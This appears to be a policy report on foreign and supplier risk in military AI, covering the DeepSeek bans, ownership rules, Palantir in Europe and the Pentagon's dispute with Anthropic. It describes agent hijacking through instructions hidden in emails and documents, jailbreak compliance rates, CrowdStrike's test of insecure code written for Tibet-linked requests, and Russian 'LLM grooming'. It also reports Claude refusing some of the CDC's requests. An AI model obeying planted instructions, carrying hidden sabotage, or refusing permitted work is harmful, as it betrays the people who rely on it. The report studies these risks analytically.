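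The civilian side of the government has been more open about its ban. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order for civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. The order dated from that summer, late July by most accounts. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the order does not apply to national security systems, private businesses or individuals.

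### The reasons for banning DeepSeek

DHS gave several reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government wide access to companies' data. Anyone who opens an account hands over personal information, and officials' questions to the chatbot could reveal what they are working on. DHS also said that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses, and cited research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

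Most of this is a good argument against using DeepSeek's app and website. But an agency that runs the downloaded weights on its own computers sends no data to China and needs no account. For that agency, only the warning about the models themselves matters, which DHS hedged with "may". Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, also notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models.

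The most detailed official evidence about the models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and several of its measures concerned security.

One risk was agent hijacking, in which an AI agent carries out instructions that an attacker has hidden in the emails or documents it reads. In a military system, a captured document might contain an instruction for the agent to forward its files. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow such instructions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

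CAISI described how it runs these tests in its later assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It hides 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of malicious task and hiding place, it uses a trial run to find the attack that works best on the model, as a prepared attacker might, then counts how often that attack succeeds in new scenarios.

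In CAISI's jailbreak tests, DeepSeek's model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. This should worry a company with a public chatbot more than an army, whose users are mostly its own staff.

On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers that matched the Chinese Communist Party's (CCP) positions. An analyst who asked for a summary of a dispute over Taiwan could therefore get a slanted answer. CAISI has continued to measure this, and its published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking include a "CCP alignment score".

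Later evaluations have mostly measured ability. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could hack. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It did complete an attack on a simulated company network, though TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that nobody was defending the network. Such results help a government judge what criminals could do with a free model, but they are not evidence that the model would act against its owner.

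CAISI's security results are a better reason for caution, but they suggest that DeepSeek's models are poorly defended, not that they are hostile. Anyone can hijack a poorly defended agent, including Russian spies and ordinary thieves. The evaluation was also partly meant to promote American AI. In NIST's announcement, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it made clear that "American AI dominates". The figures may well be right, but a buyer should look for similar tests by people with less stake in the result.

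### Tibet, Falun Gong and insecure code

In November 2025 CrowdStrike, an American security company, published a test that addressed hidden behaviour more directly. Its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and varied the description of the customer. They ran the downloaded weights themselves, so any odd results had to come from the model, not a filter on DeepSeek's website.

When requests contained no sensitive words, 19 per cent of the programs the model wrote had security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the researchers said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. In another test, the model built a website for a Uyghur community group that did not properly check who was logging in. The website it built for a football fan club had less serious flaws. The model also refused about 45 per cent of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement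 banned in China, although its visible reasoning often included a full plan for the program.

CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write worse code for China's enemies. Sabotage is possible, but the results don't fit it very well. A saboteur targeting the Pentagon would be unlikely to choose "Tibet" as the trigger and would want a flaw that appeared reliably, whereas this one appeared only slightly more often than usual.

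Censorship explains the refusals much better. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers train their models to avoid certain subjects. A model that plans a program and then refuses to write it has probably learned to stop when a forbidden name appears.

The insecure code may be a side effect of the same training. CrowdStrike speculated that a model taught to treat some groups as bad might also do worse work for them. Other researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. If that happened here, nobody in Beijing chose the flaw or even knew about it.

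A side effect is less sinister than sabotage, but it could still matter to a defence contractor, whose requests often include terms such as "Taiwan" and "People's Liberation Army". CrowdStrike tested a model from January 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A contractor with permission to use a Chinese model could easily repeat the experiment with its own vocabulary. It should also test American models this way, since they may have odd associations too.

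### Russian articles written for chatbots

Foreign influence can also reach a model built entirely in the United States. Pravda, a Russian network of around 150 websites, publishes millions of articles a year that repeat Kremlin claims. The sites have few human readers. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, suspect that the network publishes so much partly to get its claims into AI models, a practice they call "LLM grooming".

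A developer may collect the articles as training data, or a chatbot may find them when it searches the web to answer a question. Both can happen with a chatbot from any country, so excluding Chinese models does not prevent them.

Estimates of how well this works vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. That August, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that 5 per cent of the answers they collected from four chatbots repeated disinformation. Eight per cent of the answers cited the network's sites, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed.

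The two studies measured different things. NewsGuard chose 15 false claims spread by the network, and some of its prompts assumed that a claim was true or asked the chatbot to write an article supporting it, so its figure is closer to a worst case. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots mostly cited the Pravda sites on obscure subjects that reputable publications had not covered. They attributed this to a shortage of good information and found little sign that Russia had manipulated the models. NewsGuard did not publish its prompts, which makes its result harder to check, and it sells data to AI companies that want to avoid such sources.

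The lower figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see. But intelligence analysts often ask about a minor militia or a village near the front that few reporters have visited, and on those subjects a chatbot could easily rely on a Russian site. An agency can reduce the risk by limiting web searches to approved sources and having analysts open the cited article before they use it.

### American products built on Chinese models

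Section 1532 is hardest to apply to products of mixed origin. For example, an American company might download a Chinese model, train it further on repair manuals for army vehicles, and sell it to the Pentagon as a maintenance assistant. The company, its staff and its servers would all be American, but a Chinese developer would have done most of the model's training. Perplexity, an American AI company, did something similar in February 2025 when it released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions that China censors.

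Whether the Pentagon could buy such an assistant depends on which Chinese model it uses. Section 1532 covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and any "successor", but Congress defined neither term. Freshfields thinks "successor" could raise complex questions. The DHS order is clearer, because it expressly includes other companies' products. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a stricter rule in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would allow only "American AI Systems" and bar AI components from any foreign developer. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft does not explain when a system counts as "developed and produced" in the United States.

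| Product | Section 1532 (Pentagon) | DHS order (civilian agencies) | GSA's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| American product built on DeepSeek's weights | Probably banned | Banned | Banned |
| American product built on Alibaba's Qwen | Allowed, unless the secretary has issued guidance | Not covered | Banned |
| American model trained on DeepSeek's answers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

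A clear rule is still hard to enforce if the buyer cannot tell what is inside the product. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party products a major tracking challenge. If a supplier passes on the weights unchanged, the buyer can compare the file's hash with that of the published model. Further training changes the hash, but most of the weights change only slightly, so someone with both files could still see that one came from the other. A buyer who can only send the product questions has much weaker evidence, such as familiar phrasing or a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square. A model trained only on DeepSeek's answers may share none of its weights, in which case comparing the files would not reveal the connection.

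The Pentagon will often depend on what suppliers tell it. It could require them to name the base model of every AI product and keep the original files for inspection. A determined liar could still evade this requirement, but it would catch companies that never asked their own suppliers about the base model, which is probably the more common problem.

The supplier of the maintenance assistant might argue that the model's origin doesn't matter because it will run offline. Running it offline does resolve most of DHS's complaints, because the model cannot send soldiers' questions to China and DeepSeek cannot switch it off or alter it from abroad. In that respect, a downloaded Chinese model gives its user more independence than an American one that runs on the developer's servers.

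Running a Chinese-built model offline would not change how it was trained to behave or remove any backdoor. It might still slant an answer about Taiwan or write insecure code, which someone could later install on a connected system. A maintenance assistant might be an acceptable risk if a mechanic checks its advice against the manual, but a model that picks targets or writes software for weapons is not, especially when there are American alternatives.

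### What exclusion costs

Among models that anyone can download, the American alternatives are somewhat worse than the Chinese ones. In Sebastian Raschka's comparison, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. A contractor that has to use an American open model therefore gives up roughly three months of progress.

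The Pentagon itself loses less from the ban because it can pay for closed American models that are better than any open one. The ban mainly hurts small contractors that can't afford those models, and projects that need a model's weights, for example to run it on a vehicle with no network connection. It also hurts researchers who study Chinese models to learn what an enemy might do with them, although the waivers allow for this research.

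Because section 1532 automatically bans only DeepSeek and its affiliates, contractors can still legally use Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen. This limits the burden on contractors but is hard to reconcile with the reasons for the ban. Moonshot and Alibaba are subject to the same Chinese laws and censorship rules as DeepSeek. If those laws make DeepSeek's weights too dangerous for military work, they should rule out the others as well. It would make more sense to ban all Chinese models from targeting, weapons and intelligence, where a hidden fault could do the most damage, and to let contractors use any of them offline for minor tasks after testing.

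In October 2026, Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). If the restrictions cover downloads, American companies that build on Chinese models could be unable to get the next version, even if US rules allow them to use it.

### China's suspicion of American chips

The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the DHS order by accusing the United States of "overstretching" the concept of national security. For years, the Chinese government has also described American technology as a security risk. In 2023, after a security review, it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. The following year, the Financial Times reported that official guidelines were steering government offices away from Intel and AMD processors and Microsoft Windows.

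At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for China to comply with American export limits. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had "location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". It did not name the experts or publish any technical evidence.

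Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware and should never have them. He argued that hackers would eventually find and exploit any hidden way to control a chip. Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to say this, since it wanted to keep its Chinese customers. But it was also arguing against members of Congress who had proposed making exported AI chips report their location. Beijing could cite that proposal as a reason for concern, though the proposal is not evidence about the chips already on sale.

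Readers of Schneier's blog doubted that a remote shutdown would work in a military data centre, because the command could not reach a chip on an isolated network. A designer could get round this with a chip that stopped unless it received a regular signal. But the buyer would soon notice, because the chip would also stop whenever the network was down.

A fault built into the chip is a greater risk to China than a command sent over the internet, and the Pentagon is in much the same position with a downloaded Chinese model. Beijing has also responded by telling buyers to avoid the foreign product. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told China's biggest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. As in the United States, this suited domestic suppliers, above all Huawei, which wanted to sell those companies its own chips.

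## Foreign owners and foreign suppliers: US ownership rules, Palantir in Europe and Microsoft in Israel

A ban on Chinese models does not address foreign shareholders in an American contractor or a European army's dependence on an American company. Influence through shares, contracts or the law of a supplier's home country can be legal and fairly open, so governments need other ways to limit it.

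### What an American contractor must disclose

The US rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) begin with a questionnaire, Standard Form 328. A company that wants approval for classified work must submit it to DCSA, the Pentagon agency that also investigates people for clearances. The company must disclose any foreign holder of 5 per cent or more of its shares, foreign citizens on its board, foreign debts and contracts with foreign parties. It must also say whether one foreign source supplied at least 5 per cent of its income in the past year, or all foreign sources together at least 30 per cent. These duties continue after approval. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) gives the example of a company that must report a large foreign contract after signing it.

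DCSA judges the risk case by case, so it could treat a Canadian pension fund and a Chinese state fund very differently even if they bought the same number of shares. It considers whether the owner's country has a record of espionage or illegal technology transfer, whether a foreign government backs the investor, how sensitive the contractor's work is, and how well it has followed security rules in the past.

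If DCSA finds a risk, the company must accept a remedy to get or keep its approval. The table lists the main remedies, from mildest to strictest.

| Remedy | When DCSA uses it | What happens to the foreign owner |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to choose a director | The board formally shuts it out of classified information |
| Security control agreement | The owner can choose a director but does not control the company | Its director stays, alongside a cleared American with no ties to either side |
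| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | It keeps some directors, but independent Americans outnumber them |
| Proxy agreement | The owner controls the company | It keeps its shares, but cleared Americans cast the votes |
| Voting trust | The owner controls the company | It transfers legal title to its shares to cleared Americans |

According to the U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*, a special security agreement limits the classified information a company may handle, but a security control agreement does not. An owner that wants the company to do the most secret work may therefore prefer to give up its voting rights. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) called the last two remedies "negation" because the owner surrenders most of its rights to Americans approved by the government. The owner can still collect profits and normally keeps a say in a few decisions,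 such as whether to sell the company.

According to ISI Defense, which advises contractors on compliance, every remedy except the board resolution also requires a permanent security committee on the board. Such arrangements can work for a large business. The American arm of Britain's BAE Systems, a major Pentagon contractor, has operated for years under a special security agreement.

### A drone-software firm with a 30 per cent investor

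Suppose that Kestrel, an invented company in Ohio, writes software that helps military drones recognise vehicles. It has a classified contract, and its founders sell 30 per cent of the voting shares to a Swedish industrial group. Kestrel must report the sale because the stake is above the 5 per cent reporting threshold.

The remedy depends on the rights that come with the shares. If the group cannot choose a director, a board resolution may be enough. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British investor with 10 per cent of the votes and no way to appoint anyone. But a buyer of 30 per cent would usually ask for a board seat, perhaps one of five. Kestrel would then probably need a security control agreement, under which it would add an independent director approved by DCSA, set up the security committee and track its staff's contacts with the Swedish group. The group's director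 could vote on prices and hiring but could not see classified test results.

If the group also negotiates a veto over Kestrel's budget and choice of chief executive, DCSA could decide that the group effectively controls Kestrel, even though its stake is still 30 per cent, and ask for a special security agreement or a proxy agreement. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that a minority investor's veto power may call for more than the usual minority remedies. It would be wise for Kestrel's founders to settle this with DCSA before they sign.

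Even a strict agreement leaves the investor some influence. For example, the Swedish group could refuse to pay for Kestrel's next product unless the company moved some of its engineers to Stockholm. The independent directors are meant to notice such pressure, but they can't force anyone to invest.

### Extending the rules to unclassified work

Kestrel would not have faced any of this if it had only unclassified contracts. On 7 May 2026 the Pentagon proposed to change that for contracts worth more than $5 million, according to Debevoise's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026). Contractors and subcontractors would have to disclose their foreign ties and accept remedies if DCSA found a risk. The rule would exempt most purchases of commercial products.

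In its proposal, the Pentagon called the lack of checks on unclassified work "a significant vulnerability" that foreign adversaries had exploited (quoted in Venable, 2026). In the defence act for fiscal year 2020, Congress had told the Pentagon to deal with the problem, so the proposal took more than six years. Pillsbury, another law firm, reports an estimate that the rule would affect more than 37,000 companies and other organisations, nearly 20 times as many as now. DCSA would have to review them while it works through its backlog of vetting alerts. The $5 million threshold would exempt many start-ups on their first small military contract, which is when Feith thinks foreign spies begin to take an interest.

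The rules deal best with a single large shareholder. Four funds from one country could each buy 4 per cent of a company, giving them 16 per cent together without any of them reaching the 5 per cent threshold. Foreign investors can also hold shares through a venture fund with an American manager. According to Clifford Chance (2026), the proposal would require contractors to identify their foreign beneficial owners, the people or organisations that ultimately benefit from the shares. This would help, although contractors can only report the owners they know about.

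A contractor's foreign debt and foreign sales are harder to remedy than to identify. The contractor must report what it owes to foreign lenders, and Holland & Knight says a board resolution may be a sufficient remedy. The resolution can keep a lender away from secret files, but the lender can still threaten to call in the loan. DCSA can also press the company to renegotiate the loan or find other customers, which may be expensive.

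A contractor could depend heavily on one foreign market without reaching the income thresholds. If ten customers in the same country each supplied 2.5 per cent of its income, none would reach the 5 per cent threshold for a single customer, and their combined 25 per cent would fall below the 30 per cent threshold for the total. That country's government could still threaten a quarter of the company's income without owning any shares. The form's question about foreign contracts might reveal this dependence, but an independent director could not replace the lost sales.

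### How European governments judged Palantir

A European army that buys Maven has a different problem, because the whole supplier is foreign. The Swiss army studied this problem after Louis Mosley, Palantir's head in Europe, offered its chief a demonstration at a conference in June 2024. The army chief's staff gave him an assessment of about 20 pages that December. Fichter, Meyer and colleagues (2025) revealed its contents in *Wie hartnäckig Palantir die Schweiz umwarb*, published in the Swiss magazine Republik.

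The staff found the software "impressive" but advised the army to look elsewhere. They thought it would make Switzerland more dependent on an American supplier. They were also unsure who could see data shared with Palantir. They had not found a leak, but they believed the US government and its intelligence services might be able to see the data. According to TechRepublic's *UK Government Urged to Review Palantir Contracts After Swiss Security Report* (2025), they also worried that relying on Palantir's specialists could limit the army in a crisis. The Swiss defence ministry later described the warning about American access as a precaution.

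Palantir replied that its customers always keep full control of their data, as Fichter and colleagues reported in *Warum Palantir zum Risiko für die Schweiz wird* (2025). Courtney Bowman, its head of privacy and civil liberties, said the army's report relied on a limited set of search-engine results, but heise online's *Palantir vs. the "Republik"* notes that he gave no evidence for this. Palantir then sued to make the magazine Republik publish its responses. A Zurich court rejected 22 of its 23 requests, according to the Financial Times' *Palantir loses legal challenge against Swiss investigative magazine*. The ruling doesn't settle whether customers control their data, because Swiss courts don't decide in such cases whether the disputed statements are true.

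Germany's armed forces have also turned Palantir down. In April 2026 the head of the country's cyber command said it was "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*). By September the armed forces were examining offers from 30 companies (*Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative*, 2026). Three of Germany's 16 states, however, use Palantir's software.

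France has not adopted Maven for its forces either and is developing its own system, Arcadia. *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July President Macron and Chancellor Merz made Arcadia the starting point for a shared "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence. But France's domestic intelligence service turned to Palantir in 2016, after the terrorist attacks in Paris, when it needed a working product quickly.

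Britain's defence ministry, by contrast, signed its first contract with Palantir, worth £75 million, in 2022, according to the Morning Star. It agreed the much larger partnership in September 2025. The Swiss assessment led some MPs to call for tougher checks on these contracts. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, vetoed a £50 million deal between Palantir and the city's police.

*Demi idiots* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Poland has signed a contract worth about $300 million. In Warsaw, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, called the Europeans in charge of innovation "half-idiots or cowards". Poland borders Ukraine and Russia, so it has more reason than Switzerland to want the best software available now.

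Mosley gave a more useful reply in October 2026, just after Ukraine reported that its terminals for Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite service, no longer worked on fast-moving platforms. This made interceptor drones harder to use. American and Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk gave conflicting explanations, and some European officials suspected political pressure from Washington. Mosley told Reuters that Maven had "no kill switches" and that neither Palantir nor the US government could turn it off. He said customers could run it without Palantir's staff, and that any staff they used would be citizens of the customer's country with the required clearance.

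If he is right, nobody can stop Maven in the middle of a battle. But a customer could still lose updates and repairs, and without them the software would gradually become less useful, because it has to read data from new drones and satellites. The promise about staff answers part of the German objection, but a cleared German engineer at Palantir would still work for a company that has to obey American law.

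### What American law can reach

The Swiss staff's concern about the US government has a legal basis. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or court order can make an American cloud company hand over data it possesses or controls, even if the data are stored abroad. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has allowed intelligence agencies to make communications companies help them monitor foreigners outside the United States, without a separate warrant for each person. The company may also be forbidden to tell its customer.

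Storing data at home therefore offers little protection if an American company runs the data centre. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. Carniaux, under oath, said he could not, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

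Customers are better protected if only they hold the encryption keys, because the company can then hand over nothing but scrambled data. This works well for stored archives but less well for software like Maven, which must decrypt data to analyse them.

An army gets the most protection by running the software on its own servers, with its own staff and no connection to the supplier. Palantir would then have no data to hand over. American access depends on how the customer installs and runs Palantir's product, so Fair Observer's *The Hat in the Square* goes too far in treating it as an inherent feature. The remaining route to access would be a software update with a hidden change. It is unsettled whether an American court could order a company to write one. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone, then dropped the case after finding another way in.

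Running a system on domestic servers does not stop the US government from using sanctions or export controls to cut off a supplier's support. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped providing services to the court itself.

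### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft cut off part of its service in 2025 to Unit 8200, the Israeli military intelligence unit that reportedly analysed Tehran's camera footage. It is an unusually clear case of a foreign supplier limiting a state's surveillance. That August, The Guardian reported with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

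The system had been running since 2022 and collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Because it recorded the population at large, officers could go back to the calls of someone who had not been a suspect when the calls were made. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped to prepare air strikes. Much of the material was in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands.

Microsoft had said in May that it found no evidence of Israel using its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it opened a new review after the August report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the reviewers had relied on the company's own business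 records and had not looked at Israel's stored data.

Microsoft's decision may have had little practical effect. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli security official said the decision did not damage the army's capabilities. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued.

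No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by current and former Microsoft workers, called the decision a significant and unprecedented win, but objected that it left most of the company's military business with Israel untouched. People who saw the decision as accountability had a good argument, because Microsoft was enforcing a published rule on behalf of Palestinians, who had little power to challenge the recording of their calls. But the accountability was haphazard, since Microsoft's first review missed the problem and the company acted only after people inside the unit had talked to journalists.

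Others saw a danger in depending on foreign suppliers, because a private company abroad had decided what a state's intelligence service could do, with no court involved. Israeli officials had worried about this years earlier. In October 2025, the same three publications reported that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon forbids the companies from cutting off Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their normal terms.

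They also described a secret signal for cases where a foreign court obtained Israeli data and barred the company from telling Israel. The company would pay Israel a sum based on the foreign country's dialling code, so a payment of 1,000 shekels would mean the United States, whose code is +1. Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations.

There is no public sign that the US government told Microsoft to act against Unit 8200. But a supplier with the power to stop mass surveillance could also disable a legitimate air-defence system, and its next decision could follow pressure from a government or an investor. A contract could reduce this risk by requiring evidence, a warning and a hearing with an independent arbitrator before the supplier withdraws its service, though surveillance would continue during the delay.

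### What independence costs

Buying from a domestic supplier keeps foreign governments out of the relationship, but the buyer may have to wait for a weaker product. According to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, Germany has shortlisted systems that could meet about 80 per cent of its needs within a year. France hopes to have a field-ready version of Arcadia by mid-2027, and the Netherlands wants to replace its Palantir software within two years. NATO's top commander, an American general, says he has found nothing else that combines such varied data as flexibly as Palantir's software. A European army that had to fight before its new system was ready might badly need the capabilities it still lacked.

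A domestic company can also have foreign ties. Helsing, a German company that unveiled a rival military intelligence product in November 2026, has American venture funds among its investors. A buyer would need something like the FOCI questionnaire to find out what rights those funds have. Governments can also fall out with domestic suppliers, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

France plans to use several suppliers for Arcadia. If one withdraws, the others can continue, and competition may lower prices. But the army has to pay to make their products work together and to train people on each one, and every extra company brings more employees a foreign service could recruit. The suppliers may also share a weakness. For example, three French products running on the same American cloud would all stop working if that cloud did.

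A buyer with access to source code can look for hidden functions, but the search takes a lot of skilled work. Britain tried this with the Chinese company Huawei, which from 2010 paid for a centre where security-cleared British staff examined its telecoms equipment. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the inspectors could not confirm that the code they had read matched the code running in the equipment. Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks after American sanctions threatened the company's chip supply, a risk that inspecting the code could not have revealed. To inspect an AI system, a buyer would also need the model's weights, and could still miss a well-hidden backdoor in them.

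An army that already uses Maven would probably get the best value from being able to run it without Palantir. The army would need its own servers, trained administrators, copies of the installation files and a contract that lets it keep using the software after a dispute. It would pay for the extra staff and get updates later than customers who stay connected. It could test Mosley's assurance by shutting out Palantir's staff and connections for a month during an exercise and recording what stopped working. Even if nothing did, a month-long test would not show how well the software would work after two years without updates.

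This kind of independence also makes it harder for a supplier to prevent abuse. Microsoft acknowledged in May 2025 that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. If Unit 8200 had kept the recordings on its own machines, Microsoft would have had much less evidence and no cloud storage to switch off. Courts and parliaments would have had to restrain the unit instead, and Israel's had not stopped the recording.

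## The Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company tried to restrict the American armed forces' use of its Claude models. Microsoft, by contrast, kept most of a foreign army's business after restricting that army's use of its technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, relied on two laws that Congress wrote to protect government computer systems from sabotage. In August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one of them. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude.

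### The two laws

Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it feared that a global computer industry gave enemies new ways to attack the Pentagon. In 2018 it passed a broader law, section 4713 of title 41, which other agencies can also use. The table compares the two laws, drawing on *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), from the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. "Department of War" is the Pentagon's new name for itself.

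| | 2010 law (section 3252) | 2018 law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology that agencies use |
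| What the government must find | Exclusion is necessary, and no milder measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Whom it must tell | Committees of Congress, with an account of the milder measures it considered | The supplier, which must get a chance to respond first unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

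The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the older law describe the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", which suggests who counts as an adversary.

Either law lets the Pentagon refuse to buy from a supplier and stop its contractors from using that supplier as a subcontractor on the work concerned. But according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that under the 2010 law, contractors could keep using Claude for customers other than the Pentagon. It said their programmers could even use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military system. That exception is odd if the Pentagon feared sabotage, because a poisoned model could put a security flaw into the software it wrote.

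### From Top Secret clearance to exclusion

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. DCSA spent 18 months examining Anthropic before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the government approved Claude for data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the levels Microsoft's digital escorts worked with, and in July the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic. Throughout, the company's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI chooses and attacks targets by itself.

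In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the law already set the limits and that no supplier should have a veto over the armed forces.

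On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designations on 3 March.

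Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in the D.C. Circuit on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation made under the 2010 law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider orders. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

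### The danger of a supplier that can say no

The best argument for excluding Anthropic is that a commander needs to know that software will work when an operation begins, whatever the supplier's nationality. If the software refuses an instruction, the commander has the same problem whether the supplier was working for Beijing or acting on a moral objection.

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which lead it to refuse some requests. The D.C. Circuit found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem.

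Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave two further reasons for concern. He said the company's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the restrictions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the executive's question to reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but an officer planning the next operation might still wonder what Anthropic would do if it did object.

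The Pentagon also cannot see everything Anthropic has trained a model to do. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon can keep the copy it has, but that copy will soon fall behind its rivals' models. Anthropic decides how to train any newer version and whether to supply it to the Pentagon.

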